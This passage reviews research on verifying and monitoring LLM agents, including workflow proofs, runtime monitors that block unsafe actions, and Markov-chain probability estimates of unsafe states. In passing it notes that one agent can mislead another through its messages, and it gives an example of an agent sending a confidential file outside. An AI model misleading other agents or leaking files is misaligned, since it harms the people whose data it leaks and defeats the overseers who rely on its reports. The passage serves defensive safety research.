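They also argue that standard statistical bounds do not apply, because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier steps. This dependence is a problem for estimates that treat steps as separate samples. Complete runs can still be independent if the model version is fixed and each run starts without memory of the others. Counting failed runs then bounds the failure rate of the whole system directly, so the layers are mainly useful for finding out which check failed.

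The proposal also covers only a single agent. In a team, one agent can mislead another through its messages, and none of the three layers checks for this. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

### What is proved and what is estimated

Existing proofs mostly concern the software around the models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, including AgentProof, which checks the graph of steps that a workflow can follow. It handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, and 55 per cent of the 18 workflows tested broke a rule about human approval. Another system, AgentVerify, places the language model inside a finite-state machine and lets it give any permitted output at each step. Such a proof remains valid after a model update and can show that no email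 is sent without approval, whatever the model writes, but not how often the model will write a harmful email that a person then approves.

A proof may also concern the wrong property. When language models translated planning problems into a formal language on one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations had the intended meaning. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't make an agent useful. In one study, a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly.

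Only two of the surveyed studies verify systems of several agents, and according to Dantas and colleagues, both reduce the system to a single-threaded model. Only one of the surveyed studies, on a system called ProbGuard, uses probabilistic verification. ProbGuard uses records of an agent's past runs to learn a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process without choices. For example, if an agent had a confidential file open while writing an email 200 times and sent the file outside in 6 of those cases, the estimated probability of that step is 3 per cent. ProbGuard can then compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one and issue a warning if that probability is too high.

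In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, with no false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agents still completed 80 per cent of their tasks. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and checks it with a probabilistic model checker.

These results are estimates of the models' behaviour, even when the calculation on the learned chain is exact. The chain treats all situations with the same label as equivalent, although the texts behind them may lead the model to act differently. Rare events are also hard to learn, because a simple count gives a probability of zero to any step that never occurred in the records. Intervals like those of He and Parker could account for this uncertainty, but only for steps the analyst thought to include. Dantas and colleagues report no evaluation of ProbGuard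 with more than one agent.
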